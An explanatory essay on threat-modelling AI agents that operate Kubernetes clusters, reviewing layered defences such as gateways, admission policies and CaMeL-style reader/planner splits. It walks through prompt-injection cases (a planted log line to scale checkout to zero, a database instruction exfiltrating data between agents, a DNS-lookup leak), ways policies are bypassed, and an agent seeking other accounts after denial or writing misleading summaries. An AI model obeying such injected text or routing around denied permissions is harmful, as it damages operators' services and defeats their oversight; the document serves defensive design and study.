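# Threat models for AI agents that run in ordinary cloud infrastructure

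## What cloud security assumes about software, and how an AI agent differs

Most companies that run software in a cloud package it in containers. A container holds one program and the files it needs. The machine isolates its containers from one another, but they all share its operating-system kernel. An orchestrator, nearly always Kubernetes, starts the containers, spreads them across a group of machines called a cluster, and restarts them when they fail. Other tools encrypt the traffic between programs, control which programs may communicate with each other, and record what happens. Engineers built all of this for programs that behave roughly as their code specifies.

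An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it judges the task done. Operations teams have begun to run such agents inside their clusters. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists the tasks they give agents, which include sorting alerts, reading logs and metrics, applying fixes and writing short diagnostic scripts. The agent usually runs in a container like any other program. Whether the protections around that container still work depends on the threats they were designed to stop, which a threat model sets out.

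### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what someone wants to protect, from whom or what, and which parts of the system they rely on. For example, a company might keep customer records in a database. The records are the asset. The adversary might be an outsider who has broken into the company's web server and can do whatever that access allows, such as running code there and querying the database. The trusted base is everything whose failure would invalidate the security claim, including the kernel and the service that checks passwords. The security claim is that an outsider who controls the web server cannot read the records of customers who are not logged in, provided the kernel and the password service work correctly.

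Nobody can check a security claim without the other parts of the threat model. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls security a negative requirement. To prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, its designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat, which nobody can do. A threat model narrows the task to defending against a stated adversary with stated abilities, so the resulting claim doesn't cover anyone stronger.

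To look for threats within those bounds, many security teams use STRIDE, a checklist whose letters name six things that can go wrong with a component. Spoofing is posing as another user or program. Tampering is changing data or code without authority. Repudiation is acting without leaving proof of who acted. Information disclosure is exposing data to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Denial of service is making a system unavailable to its users. Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that nobody granted. Saltzer and Schroeder listed only unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. STRIDE adds spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege, which often lead to those three.

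### Cilium's eight attackers

Cilium connects the containers in a Kubernetes cluster and enforces rules about which of them may exchange traffic. It does much of this through eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Cilium's *Threat Model* covers an up-to-date production installation and excludes supply-chain attacks, in which someone slips bad code into Cilium itself. It lists five things to protect: the Cilium agent on each machine (an ordinary background program with no AI in it), Cilium's stored configuration, its eBPF programs, the network packets it handles, and the traffic records that its monitoring component, Hubble, collects. It then applies STRIDE to eight attackers at different points in the cluster.

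| Attacker | Starting position | What the attacker can do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes workload | Runs any code in one unprivileged container | Starve Cilium of resources, if the container has no resource limits | Resource limits; detection at run time |
| Limited-privilege host | Runs code in the machine's own process or network space, without root rights | Send traffic that escapes container-level network rules | Patched, minimal container images; no host-level privileges |
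| Root-equivalent host | Controls one machine fully | Everything in STRIDE | Review of privileged workloads; audit logs in an external store |
| Man-in-the-middle | Sits on the network between machines | Inspect, change or inject traffic | Encryption between workloads |
| Network | Can send packets to machines but not see the replies | Inject traffic | Encryption between workloads |
| Kubernetes API server | Holds credentials for the cluster's control interface | Change cluster state; turn one compromised machine into several | Narrow permissions; audit logs with alerts |
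| Key-value store | Holds credentials for the external database where Cilium may keep its state | Give any container any identity; reroute traffic | A separate database; restricted access to its credentials |
| Hubble data | Can reach the systems that hold traffic records | Nothing, if the operator has configured access and encryption correctly | Encryption; access rules |

The maintainers define each attacker in the table by position and starting privileges, not by motive or skill. This makes the scheme easy to reuse for an AI agent, because one can place the agent in a row without first determining its goals.

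Cilium's maintainers see "no potential for compromise of the Cilium stack" by a workload attacker, but they assume the attacker's container has no elevated privileges on the host or in Kubernetes. An agent that repairs a cluster often needs such privileges. Like the workload attacker, it starts in an ordinary container, but it also holds or can reach credentials for the API server. This puts it in a much more dangerous category, though how dangerous depends on what those credentials permit.

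### What each layer decides

Kubernetes decides where code runs and how much of a machine it may use. For each container, an engineer sets a request and a limit for processor time and memory. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the scheduler picks a machine with enough capacity for the combined requests of all its containers, and the Linux kernel enforces the limits. The kernel slows a container that reaches its processor limit. It may kill one that exceeds its memory limit, but only when it detects that memory is running short, so a container can stay over that limit for a while.

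Kubernetes also restricts changes to the cluster. People and programs make these changes through the API server, where roles determine which accounts may perform which operations on which kinds of object. None of these checks depends on why a program requests memory or why an account tries to delete something. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, pointed out in March 2026 that when a cluster runs a language model, its containers can be healthy and its logs clean even though nothing in the cluster has judged whether to accept a prompt or whether the model should have a given tool.

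A service mesh controls which programs may connect to which. Istio, a widely used one, routes each program's traffic through a proxy, and Istio's *Security* describes how the proxies handle a connection. Every program receives a certificate that proves its identity. When one program calls another, their proxies check each other's certificates and encrypt the connection, and the caller's proxy confirms that the receiving program's identity is authorized to run that service. The receiving proxy then checks the request against the operator's rules and allows or denies it. If the operator has written no rules for a program, Istio allows every request to it. Programs also accept unencrypted traffic unless the operator turns on strict mode.

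Cloud monitoring records connections, system calls and API requests. In a Cilium cluster, for example, Hubble records network flows, Tetragon tracks what processes do at the kernel level, and the API server's audit log lists the requests it receives. Alerts come from prewritten rules or from departures from a baseline of normal behaviour. The logs don't include an agent's stated reason for making a request unless the team records it separately.

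### What the rules take for granted

People set resource limits, network rules and alert thresholds based on what they know about a program. In InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes*, engineers who run a diagnostic agent describe the expectation that a workload will have a defined set of dependencies, call a defined list of outside services and use resources predictably. For example, a payment service that connects to one database and one bank gets a network rule with two entries, and traffic to anywhere else warrants an urgent alert.

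They also expect to be able to review what the program does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses Android apps as its example. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and picks its permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs each permission.

Finally, cloud security assumes that software keeps data separate from commands. Operating systems use processor features to mark memory as writable or executable but not both, so that outside data cannot run as code. Databases have prepared statements, which fix the query before the user's text is added. A log collector can safely store the line "delete the payments service" because it doesn't treat log text as commands.

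The people who write the rules make most of these assumptions. The isolation mechanisms depend on fewer of them. The kernel applies a memory limit to any program, and Cilium's threat model already includes an attacker who runs arbitrary code in a workload. An agent makes it harder to decide what access to allow, but it doesn't weaken the container's isolation.

### The agent loop

Suppose an alert shows that a shop's checkout page is timing out, and an agent has to find out why and fix it.

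**The agent receives its goal.** A conventional repair script for this alert would contain its steps, and a colleague could read them before anyone ran it. People can also read the agent's surrounding code and written instructions, but these do not settle what it will do. Podala Narasimha describes its behaviour as a function of the model, the prompt and every piece of content that enters its context during the task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the agent as synthesising many programs on the fly, perhaps with no developer's intent behind them beyond the user's request. Most of what a reviewer would need to check therefore does not exist before deployment.

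**The model reads its context.** The model processes its instructions, the alert, descriptions of the available tools and extracts from logs together, as one stream of tokens called the context. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "instruction boundary collapse", because the model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell a privileged instruction from text that merely looks like one. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it and follow it as an instruction. A log line that has no effect on a log collector can therefore change what an agent does, and an attacker may need only the ability to make some program write a log entry.

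An agent told to ignore every instruction it finds in data would lose too much of its usefulness. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. It finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, as a good assistant would. Tool documentation, too, is useful only if it changes the agent's behaviour. They compare this with programs that load new code while running, as web browsers do constantly, so the difficulty is not wholly new. But a browser can usually identify the address a script came from and run it in a restricted compartment. For an instruction inside a model's context, the origin is hard to establish, and the compartments are missing or work only with some probability.

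**The agent chooses a tool call.** A tool call is a request to run a named function with chosen arguments, such as searching the last hour of database logs. In the InfoQ engineers' system, one investigation might query a log service and stop, while another might chain calls for network telemetry, performance metrics, security events and a network map. A simple case used about 200 megabytes of memory and took ninety seconds, but a failure spanning four domains could use four gigabytes and take fifteen minutes. A single container held credentials for four or five domains.

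The paper concludes that nobody can set static resource limits for an agent or write a network policy that covers whatever it will turn out to need. Yet the paper's own configuration caps an investigation at four gigabytes and fifteen minutes, and restricts outgoing traffic to approved categories of destination. An outer boundary is therefore possible, but a tight rule for one investigation could not be written before it began, so each investigation has access that it may never use.

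The tool's result joins the agent's context and influences its next choice. This weakens the separation of data and commands a second time, even if the agent never obeys an injected instruction. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker can supply false evidence instead of instructions. If a forged metric shows the payment database as idle, the agent may reason soundly from that bad data and restart it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concedes a similar limit in its own proposals: adversarial data can still reach a tool's arguments even after someone has solved the problem of separating instructions from data.

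**The agent continues or stops.** It judges for itself whether the task is done. Small early mistakes affect every later step, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that success rates fall as tasks get longer. Monitoring is also harder because two investigations that start from the same alert can proceed quite differently. According to the InfoQ engineers, this makes it impossible to define a baseline for anomaly detection. As a partial substitute, they count the cycles in which the agent forms and tests a hypothesis, and cut off a simple investigation after eight cycles or twice the 95th percentile of successful runs, whichever comes first. This limit catches an agent that keeps repeating itself, but not one that does the wrong thing in a few cycles.

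**An agent's memory may outlast its container.** Replacing a container normally gives a clean start, which is partly why the InfoQ engineers run every investigation as a fresh Kubernetes job. But many agents keep notes or a searchable memory outside the container. If that store contains poisoned text, the agent can load it in a later session and treat it as trusted background, even after Kubernetes has deleted the container that first read it.

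### Reasoning about constraints

Ordinary programs also run into limits, but what an agent does next is harder to predict. People often describe this by saying that the agent "reasons about its own constraints". This can be defined operationally to mean that the agent represents a limit and that the representation affects its next action. The limit may be a blocked network address, a permission that the API server denies, or a statement in the agent's instructions. The representation is often just text. For example, a denial comes back as a tool result, and what the model writes next depends on it. This doesn't require consciousness or malice. An experimenter can test for it by varying the limit, or what the agent reads about the limit, and checking whether the agent's later actions change accordingly.

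A retry script and an AI agent both react to errors, but a programmer wrote the script's responses in advance, and a reviewer can list them all. An agent that lacks permission to restart a service might report the refusal, ask a person for access, look for another account that has the permission, or find a different tool with the same effect. An operator would welcome the report and probably the request, but no one planned the last two responses to that error.

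Even a well-run deployment routinely denies an agent access. The InfoQ engineers promote their agent through four phases of trust, from silent observation to autonomous repair. The same code requests the same credentials in every phase, and the credential store grants or denies them according to the phase, so denials are normal in the early phases.

This makes accidental gaps matter more. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors which open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use rarely includes attempts to use those paths. An agent may make such attempts in normal use. If its intended route fails, it may try a forgotten permission that an ordinary service would have left unused for years. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accordingly treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted base, much as a kernel must handle any system call a hostile process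 might make. Its threat model neither assumes nor rules out that the model has bad objectives. That seems the right default for an engineer, since a forbidden request does the same damage whether it comes from an injected instruction, a mistake or a goal the developers did not intend.

### Four older ideas

Computer scientists worked on untrusted programs long before language models, and four of their ideas come up constantly in the design of agent systems.

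*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the confinement problem, in which a customer wants to run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak the data by writing to a file the owner can read or, less obviously, by encoding it in the bill for its services or varying its load on the machine in a pattern another program can read. Total isolation, meaning the program calls no other program, would be enough, but Lampson judged it impractical. A more usable rule, transitivity, requires that anything a confined program calls be either trusted or confined.

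Transitivity is demanding for an agent because most of what it does is call tools, and every tool must either join the trusted base or be confined itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a small failure of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran one network-diagnostic command without asking. A prompt injection used the address lookup triggered by that command to send secrets out. Like Lampson's bill, the lookup had a legitimate purpose but could also carry a message.

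A confused deputy is a program that someone else leads into misusing its legitimate authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a computer time-sharing company. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler's inability to separate the user's authority from its own. Hardy favoured capabilities, tokens that both name a file and authorise its use, so that a program writes for a user only with a token the user supplied. An agent that reads a stranger's log line and acts on it with its own cluster credentials is in the same position as the compiler, with the added problem that the stranger's instructions are in ordinary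 prose.

Saltzer and Schroeder define least privilege as the principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy allows the agent to open that issue and write in its comment box, and to do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change. Clearing the agent's context and deriving a new policy is secure but discards what the agent has learned. Keeping the context means deriving the new policy while the context contains untrusted text.

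Even a correct list of an agent's permissions can mislead a reviewer who checks them one at a time. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that this kind of review misses what an agent can do by chaining permissions. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but still have the authority to approve someone else's access, or be able to influence a second agent that already has it. A reviewer would have to examine combinations of permissions, and the number of combinations grows quickly in a system of several agents.

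Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The reference monitor does this checking and is part of the trusted base. For agents, the hard part is choosing where to put it. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a policy about clicks would mean very little. Christodorescu and colleagues point to a system called ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that the clicks produce, because actions have a recognisable meaning at that level. They are rightly sceptical of another approach, in which a second language model judges each action. Even if that model correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests, an attacker can still search for the other one per cent. The objection is to relying on such a model alone, since it can still reduce the number of successful attacks.

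Even a monitor that checks every request will allow harmful actions if its policy permits them. Podala Narasimha notes that Kubernetes roles cannot let an account change the number of running copies of a service while forbidding it to set that number to zero. An agent with this permission can therefore shut down a shop's checkout and still pass the role check.

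## A threat model for an agent that operates a Kubernetes cluster

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 threat model for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters works through four attacks, one of which involves an agent that can scale a service to zero. The paper is a design study with configuration files and a table that matches threats to controls, but no experiments. Readers can still check much of it by comparing the prose with the printed configuration, and both with Kubernetes' documentation.

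### The system and what it trusts

The design divides the cluster into namespaces, which are named subdivisions with their own permissions. One namespace holds two agents, a planner that decides what to do and a reader that goes through logs and metrics for the planner. Neither has access to the API server. Their network rules let them reach the model provider and a gateway, a proxy that receives every tool call.

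The tool servers run behind the gateway in a second namespace, where they hold the credentials and carry out the calls. One works on Kubernetes objects, another fetches logs and metrics, another proposes changes to configuration files, and another creates sandboxes. Scripts that the agents write run in these sandboxes, which are in a third namespace and have no Kubernetes permissions or network egress.

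Suppose an alert reports a high error rate in a shop's checkout service. The planner has the reader summarise the recent logs. The reader fetches them through the gateway, which confirms that the reader has read access to the service's namespace, and returns a summary. The planner then proposes restarting the service. The gateway holds this call until an on-call engineer approves it, then forwards it to the Kubernetes tool server, which sends a request to the API server. The API server runs its own checks before making the change. A single trace records every step.

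The security argument relies on the gateway, the policy engine that makes its decisions, the API server, the system that issues workload identities and the software that isolates the sandboxes. The model is outside this trusted base, and so are the text it reads and the code it writes. Tool servers are partly trusted, since they hold the credentials, but the gateway treats their responses as untrusted input. An attacker who took over the Kubernetes tool server could send requests to the API server without passing through the gateway, and only the tool server's narrow role and the API server's own rules would limit those requests.

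The paper covers threats to credentials, confidential data, the agent's stored memory, the record of who did what and the availability of running services. Most of its attackers start with little access. One controls an ordinary program in the cluster and can write to its logs. Another runs a third-party tool server that the company approved months ago. The first would be a workload attacker in Cilium's scheme, in the least privileged row of the table. Such an attacker gains stronger permissions through the agent. The model also includes a case, labelled A5, in which the agent causes harm without an adversary. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops, an example of this case, the most likely harm in practice.

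### Giving the attacker control of the agent

Podala Narasimha requires every guarantee to hold even if prompt injection has fully compromised the agent, so the threat model must specify which outcomes remain impossible whatever the agent requests.

The analysis assumes the model is compromised because estimates of how often a model resists attack vary too much to be a good basis for a security claim. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) placed hostile text in cloud logs, and eight models with permission to fix problems ran the planted command in between 0 and 86.2 per cent of trials, depending on the model. The assumption also lets a company change models without redoing the analysis. Better models still help, because they reduce how often the other defences have to stop an attack.

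The design does not stop a compromised agent from reading whatever its role allows, proposing changes to configuration files or asking for restarts. When the agent asks for a restart in production, the engineer reviewing the request sees the requester, the agent's rationale, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. An attacker may have written the rationale, so the engineer should decide based on the arguments and the preview, and not count a persuasive rationale as evidence.

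The paper derives nine design principles from this premise. The two central ones are complete mediation of tool calls and never letting one component combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch a secret and transmit it. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. The principles lead to seven technical layers and a set of governance rules.

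| Layer | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Identity (L1) | A separate identity for each agent and tool server, with no static keys |
| API-server policy (L2) | Roles; rules on the content of requests; signature checks on container images |
| Sandbox (L3) | A separate kernel boundary between generated code and the host machine |
| Egress (L4) | Network rules that allow only listed destinations |
| Gateway (L5) | Checks on callers, tools and arguments; fixed tool descriptions; rate limits |
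| Data handling (L6) | Secrets kept out of the model's context; redacted logs; labelled memories; reading separated from planning |
| Detection (L7) | Monitoring of system calls and audit logs; a switch that disables the agent |
| Governance (G) | Human approval; levels of autonomy; budgets for changes and spending |

Most of these controls are familiar to platform teams, and Podala Narasimha compares the agent to an untrusted tenant on a shared cluster. *Every layer counts* (Red Hat, 2026) describes the same general design. Red Hat talked to engineers who run agents on Kubernetes and found that the successful teams combine several layers. Red Hat sells a platform for this, and its evidence is conversations, which support layering but don't show how much each layer contributes.

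The paper lists ten classes of threat and marks each layer as a primary or supporting control against them. The table below rearranges that matrix and adds a short description of each threat.

| Threat | What goes wrong | Primary controls | Supporting controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Goal hijack | Text the agent reads changes what it tries to do | API-server policy, gateway, data handling, governance | Identity, egress, detection |
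| T2 Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool with harmful arguments | API-server policy, gateway, governance | Detection |
| T3 Confused deputy | The agent uses its authority for someone who lacks it | Identity, API-server policy | Gateway, detection |
| T4 Tool supply chain | A tool or its description becomes hostile | Gateway | API-server policy, sandbox, egress, detection, governance |
| T5 Code execution and escape | Code the agent writes attacks the machine beneath it | Sandbox, detection | Identity, egress |
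| T6 Exfiltration | Confidential data leaves the cluster | Egress, data handling | Identity, gateway, detection |
| T7 Memory poisoning | Hostile text enters the agent's long-term memory | Data handling | Identity, sandbox, gateway, governance |
| T8 Runaway action | The agent repeats a harmful action, with no attacker involved | Gateway, detection, governance | API-server policy |
| T9 Inter-agent spoofing | Someone poses as another agent | Gateway | Egress |
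| T10 Repudiation | Nobody can establish who caused an action | Identity, gateway, governance | Detection |

### A hostile log line reaches the reader

In the first worked attack, someone who controls a program in the payments namespace writes a log line with an instruction for any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero. If a single agent reads the logs and holds broad permissions, the attack succeeds whenever the model follows the instruction. According to Podala Narasimha, in the layered design the attack must defeat three independent enforcement points: the split between reader and planner, the gateway, and the API server's admission policy.

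The split comes from CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data, and writes a Python program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. A second, quarantined model has no privileged tools and processes untrusted text when the program needs it, for example to summarise a document. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before each tool call. Hostile text can change a value, which can change which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new branch.

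On Kubernetes, the paper turns the two models into two agents in separate containers with separate identities and tools. This is easy to deploy, but it gives up an important part of CaMeL, whose privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output because that output stays in a program variable. The planner on Kubernetes reads the reader's summary as quoted data, so a hostile instruction left in the summary reaches the model that chooses actions. Elsewhere in the paper, Podala Narasimha says that labelling tool output as quoted data reduces injection but does not form a boundary, and the same is true of the summary.

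Peters-Gill and colleagues show how a planted instruction can pass between agents even when CaMeL protects each of them. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. The database contained an instruction to also send the data to an outside email address. The instruction did not change the first two agents' programs. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to its program.

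Their remedy uses two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. On a benchmark with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with the two channels. So the failure they constructed is real but was rare in their benchmark. The Kubernetes design has neither CaMeL's interpreter nor the separate channels, so none of these rates is an estimate of its own.

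Adding full CaMeL could leave more of the agent's tasks unfinished. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents, at comparable task performance. Later reruns were less favourable. *MetaPermit* (2026) counts 5,581 attack trials in which CaMeL resisted the attack but failed to complete the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping. An agent that stops that early is safe partly because it does so little. All those trials used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, without special tuning.

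*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a similar trade-off. With CaMeL's policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but usefulness collapsed. Stronger models may reduce this loss, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version tended to sacrifice less usefulness as models became more capable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which studies agents that operate a desktop, also reports a token overhead of 1.88× over an undefended agent.

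Incident diagnosis seems particularly hard to fit into CaMeL. An engineer usually decides what to check next after seeing the last result, whereas a CaMeL program has to account for the possible results before the agent reads any logs. This may be why the Kubernetes version lets the planner see a summary. That compromise is reasonable for an operations team, but it means the split only makes the attack less likely, by an unknown amount. If the attacker controls the planner, as the paper's premise allows, the gateway is the first control that can refuse the request.

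### The gateway checks the arguments

For each call, the gateway sends the policy engine a structured request containing the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and session details. The policy engine evaluates the request against rules that people wrote in advance. A list of the tools each agent may use wouldn't help with checkout, because the agent legitimately needs the scaling tool and the harm comes from the number it supplies.

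The paper's example policy lets an agent use four read-only tools within its own namespaces and open a pull request, which is a proposed change to configuration files, in an approved repository. In production, the agent needs a person's approval to scale or restart a service or to take a machine out of scheduling. The policy always forbids scaling a service to zero and denies any action that no rule allows.

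The gateway therefore rejects the log-line attack even if the attacker fully controls the planner. If the attacker asked for one copy of checkout instead of zero, the policy would send the call to an engineer for approval. The approval covers only that tool with those exact arguments, and it expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for another change.

This is much stronger protection than the reader and planner split, but it only works if someone has thought to write the rule. Forbidding zero copies is easy. Choosing a sensible minimum is harder, because one copy might be plenty for an internal report generator but disastrous for checkout on a busy day. The policy's author needs to know each service's normal load, and the right number may change from hour to hour.

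The printed policy also conflicts with Podala Narasimha's table of autonomy levels. The table lets agents make direct changes automatically in development, with a notification in staging and with approval in production. The policy permits scaling and restarts only in namespaces whose names start with "prod-", so the gateway would refuse them in development. The mistake is on the safe side, but it shows how easily a policy and its documentation can diverge, even in a short example.

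### The API server checks the object

If a faulty gateway rule lets the call through, the Kubernetes tool server sends the request to the API server. The API server authenticates the caller and then checks the caller's roles, which grant verbs such as get, update or delete. Reducing checkout from ten copies to three and reducing it to zero are both updates to the same object. The requests differ only in a number in the body, which the role system does not check. A role must therefore allow both changes or forbid both, unless Kubernetes adds a separate verb for scaling to zero.

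Admission control runs after the role check and can check the number of copies a request sets. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes rules that the API server evaluates against the object in a request. One example, `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, rejects any deployment (the Kubernetes object that describes a service and how many copies of it should run) with more than five copies. A rule can also refer to the object as it was before the change, so an operator could forbid a request that removes more than half of a service's copies at once. For checkout, that might be more useful than a ban on zero copies.

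Every change to the cluster's objects goes through the API server, so Podala Narasimha describes this layer as impossible to bypass. But a rule checks only the requests it covers, and whether it covers this request depends on several details.

An admission policy has no effect until an administrator adds a second object, a binding, that activates it and sets its scope. The binding also determines whether Kubernetes rejects a request that violates the policy, issues a warning or only records the violation in the audit log, so a policy whose name suggests enforcement may only warn.

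According to Kyverno's *Restrict Scale*, from the documentation of a Kubernetes policy tool, scaling commands for services such as deployments go through a separate "scale" subresource, so a rule on the number of copies must cover that subresource too. Kubernetes' official tutorial *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* includes a rule that requires at least two copies, and suggests testing it by scaling a deployment to zero. The rule names only the deployment itself, so the command may succeed.

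**The policy must match the account that sends the request.** The policy printed in Podala Narasimha's paper applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace. But the agents have no access to the API server, so the request comes from the Kubernetes tool server, whose account is in a different namespace. The API server skips a policy when one of its match conditions is false, so the printed policy would not apply to the request it is meant to stop. In the paper's description of the architecture, the bindings cover both agent and tool identities, so the intended design is sound but the example needs correcting. A similar gap can arise if the tool server impersonates a human user. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* explains that the API server then replaces the requester's details with the user's, so a policy that looks for an agent's account may no longer match.

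**Zero may look like a missing value.** The printed rule accepts requests that don't specify a number of copies. In source code from Kubernetes (2016), the number in a scale request is an optional field that the software omits when its value is zero. Whether this defeats the rule depends on how the API server reconstructs the request before evaluating it. An operator should test this using the tool server's own account and a service that nobody needs.

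These configuration problems are ordinary and simple to fix, but they weaken the claim that three independent enforcement points protect checkout. Under the paper's premise, the split between reader and planner cannot stop a planner that the attacker already controls, and the admission rule as printed may never run. The gateway, which the admission rule was supposed to back up, may therefore be the only protection left.

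The agent could also reach the same outcome more slowly by opening a pull request in an approved repository, which the gateway allows without checking what the request would change. Once a person merges it, a deployment tool such as Argo CD applies the change using its own account, so an admission rule limited to agents and their tools would not cover it. If an agent proposed setting checkout to zero copies, only the reviewer could stop it. The reviewer would probably notice a zero but might miss a subtler mistake in a long configuration change. An operator could close much of this gap by applying the minimum to every account in the production namespaces, with exceptions for a few named administrators.

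### Removing one layer at a time

Podala Narasimha concludes from the coverage matrix that every threat has at least two layers against it and at least one primary control that runs outside the agent. Both conclusions are true of the printed matrix, but neither shows what would happen if a layer failed. A simple way to find out is to delete one layer at a time and look for threats that no longer have a primary control.

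Six of the eight deletions leave every threat with at least one. The exceptions are the gateway and data handling.

The gateway is the only primary control against tool supply chain attacks and spoofing between agents. It records a fingerprint of each tool's description when the company approves it. If the description later changes, the gateway quarantines the tool server until someone reviews it. The gateway also rejects tools with confusingly similar names. Without the gateway, the API server would still check the signature on the tool server's container image, but a valid signature doesn't show that a tool's description is accurate. Egress rules would still limit where a hostile tool server could send data.

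Egress is the only supporting control against spoofing. Network rules can restrict which containers connect to each other, but they cannot verify that a message from a permitted container comes from the agent it names.

Without the data-handling layer, the paper's design has no primary control against memory poisoning. This layer records the source of every memory, requires review before content from untrusted tools becomes a memory, and keeps earlier versions so that an operator can undo an attack. The gateway could still limit calls to a memory tool, but it cannot check whether a stored sentence is true.

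The matrix also omits some dependencies between layers. The gateway holds calls that need approval and enforces the agents' budgets, so removing it disables much of the governance layer too. API-server policy would then be the only working primary control against tool misuse, although the matrix shows two besides the gateway. Detection would be the only one left against runaway action. The matrix has no mark for identity against spoofing, but the gateway uses workload identities to recognise the agents that call it, so its protection against spoofing would fail if the identity system did.

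The agents have no other route to their tools, so if the gateway crashes they can do nothing, which is safe but inconvenient during an outage. If an incorrect rule makes the gateway approve everything, the agents keep working without one of the main protections. A deletion test on a real cluster should therefore leave the gateway running and make it approve everything.

Some deletions leave a primary control much weaker than the one removed. Without the sandbox, the matrix still lists detection as a primary control against hostile code. The paper's example of detection is a rule that kills a sandboxed process when it tries to open a file where Kubernetes or the cloud provider may keep credentials. That helps against credential theft, but a program can attack the kernel without opening such a file.

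The paper's text and its matrix differ slightly on exfiltration. The text describes the gateway as a preventive control with an independent backup, while the matrix gives it only a supporting role. The two primary controls are egress rules and keeping secrets away from the agent. The printed egress rule lets the agents connect only to the gateway and the model provider, but it also lets them look up any domain name, and secrets left Claude Code through such lookups in the case described earlier. A stricter rule would allow lookups only for the names the agents need.

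Real clusters can lack some of these layers. According to Podala Narasimha, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service had no managed sandbox runtime in late 2026, and its built-in network rules could not filter traffic by domain name, so customers had to install both capabilities themselves. Microsoft and Google offered native versions with limits, such as Google's cap of 50 addresses for each domain name. Because the matrix gives these layers the same marks on all three clouds, a company should fill it in again for the controls it has installed.

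### Harm within the rules, and the missing measurements

Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. An engineer may approve a service restart at a bad time because the request looked normal. If the agent asks often enough, people may begin to approve its requests without much thought, and requiring more approvals could make this worse.

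This limitation is the most serious because it applies even if every component works as designed. The log-line attack is an unusually easy case because everyone agrees that the action is wrong and a single number identifies it. Most operational decisions depend on context that a policy engine doesn't have. The paper's design leaves these decisions to people, despite the delay.

A compromised agent can also mislead people while staying within its permissions. It might write a reassuring summary of an incident that is still under way, or propose a configuration change with a small but harmful error. Podala Narasimha concludes that the defense against this depends on the quality of human review, which infrastructure cannot supply.

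Sensitive data can also leave through the model provider. The agents have to send their context to the provider to work, so the egress rules must allow that traffic. Redacting logs reduces what the agents send, and contracts can limit what the provider does with the rest. Neither helps if an agent needs the sensitive data for its task.

The controls also add risks. A flaw in the policy engine or the sandbox software could break the security claim, so both are part of the trusted base. The design also spreads related rules across the gateway, the API server and the network, and these can become inconsistent as people edit them. The mismatches in the paper's printed examples are small instances of this problem.

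Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates and no figures for delay or cost. The marks in the coverage matrix are the author's own assessment. The paper proposes four kinds of experiment to replace them with evidence:

- A benchmark would place hostile text in logs, tickets, tool descriptions and other material that an agent reads in a cluster. Researchers would measure attack success and completed work with no controls, with defences in the prompt only, with each layer alone and with all of them.
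- Bypass tests would disable the layers above each enforcement point, to find out whether the remaining one can stop the harm alone.
- Overhead tests would measure how much the gateway, the policy engine and the sandboxes slow the agent down.
- A study of operators would count the approvals in each incident and how long they take, as a rough measure of fatigue.

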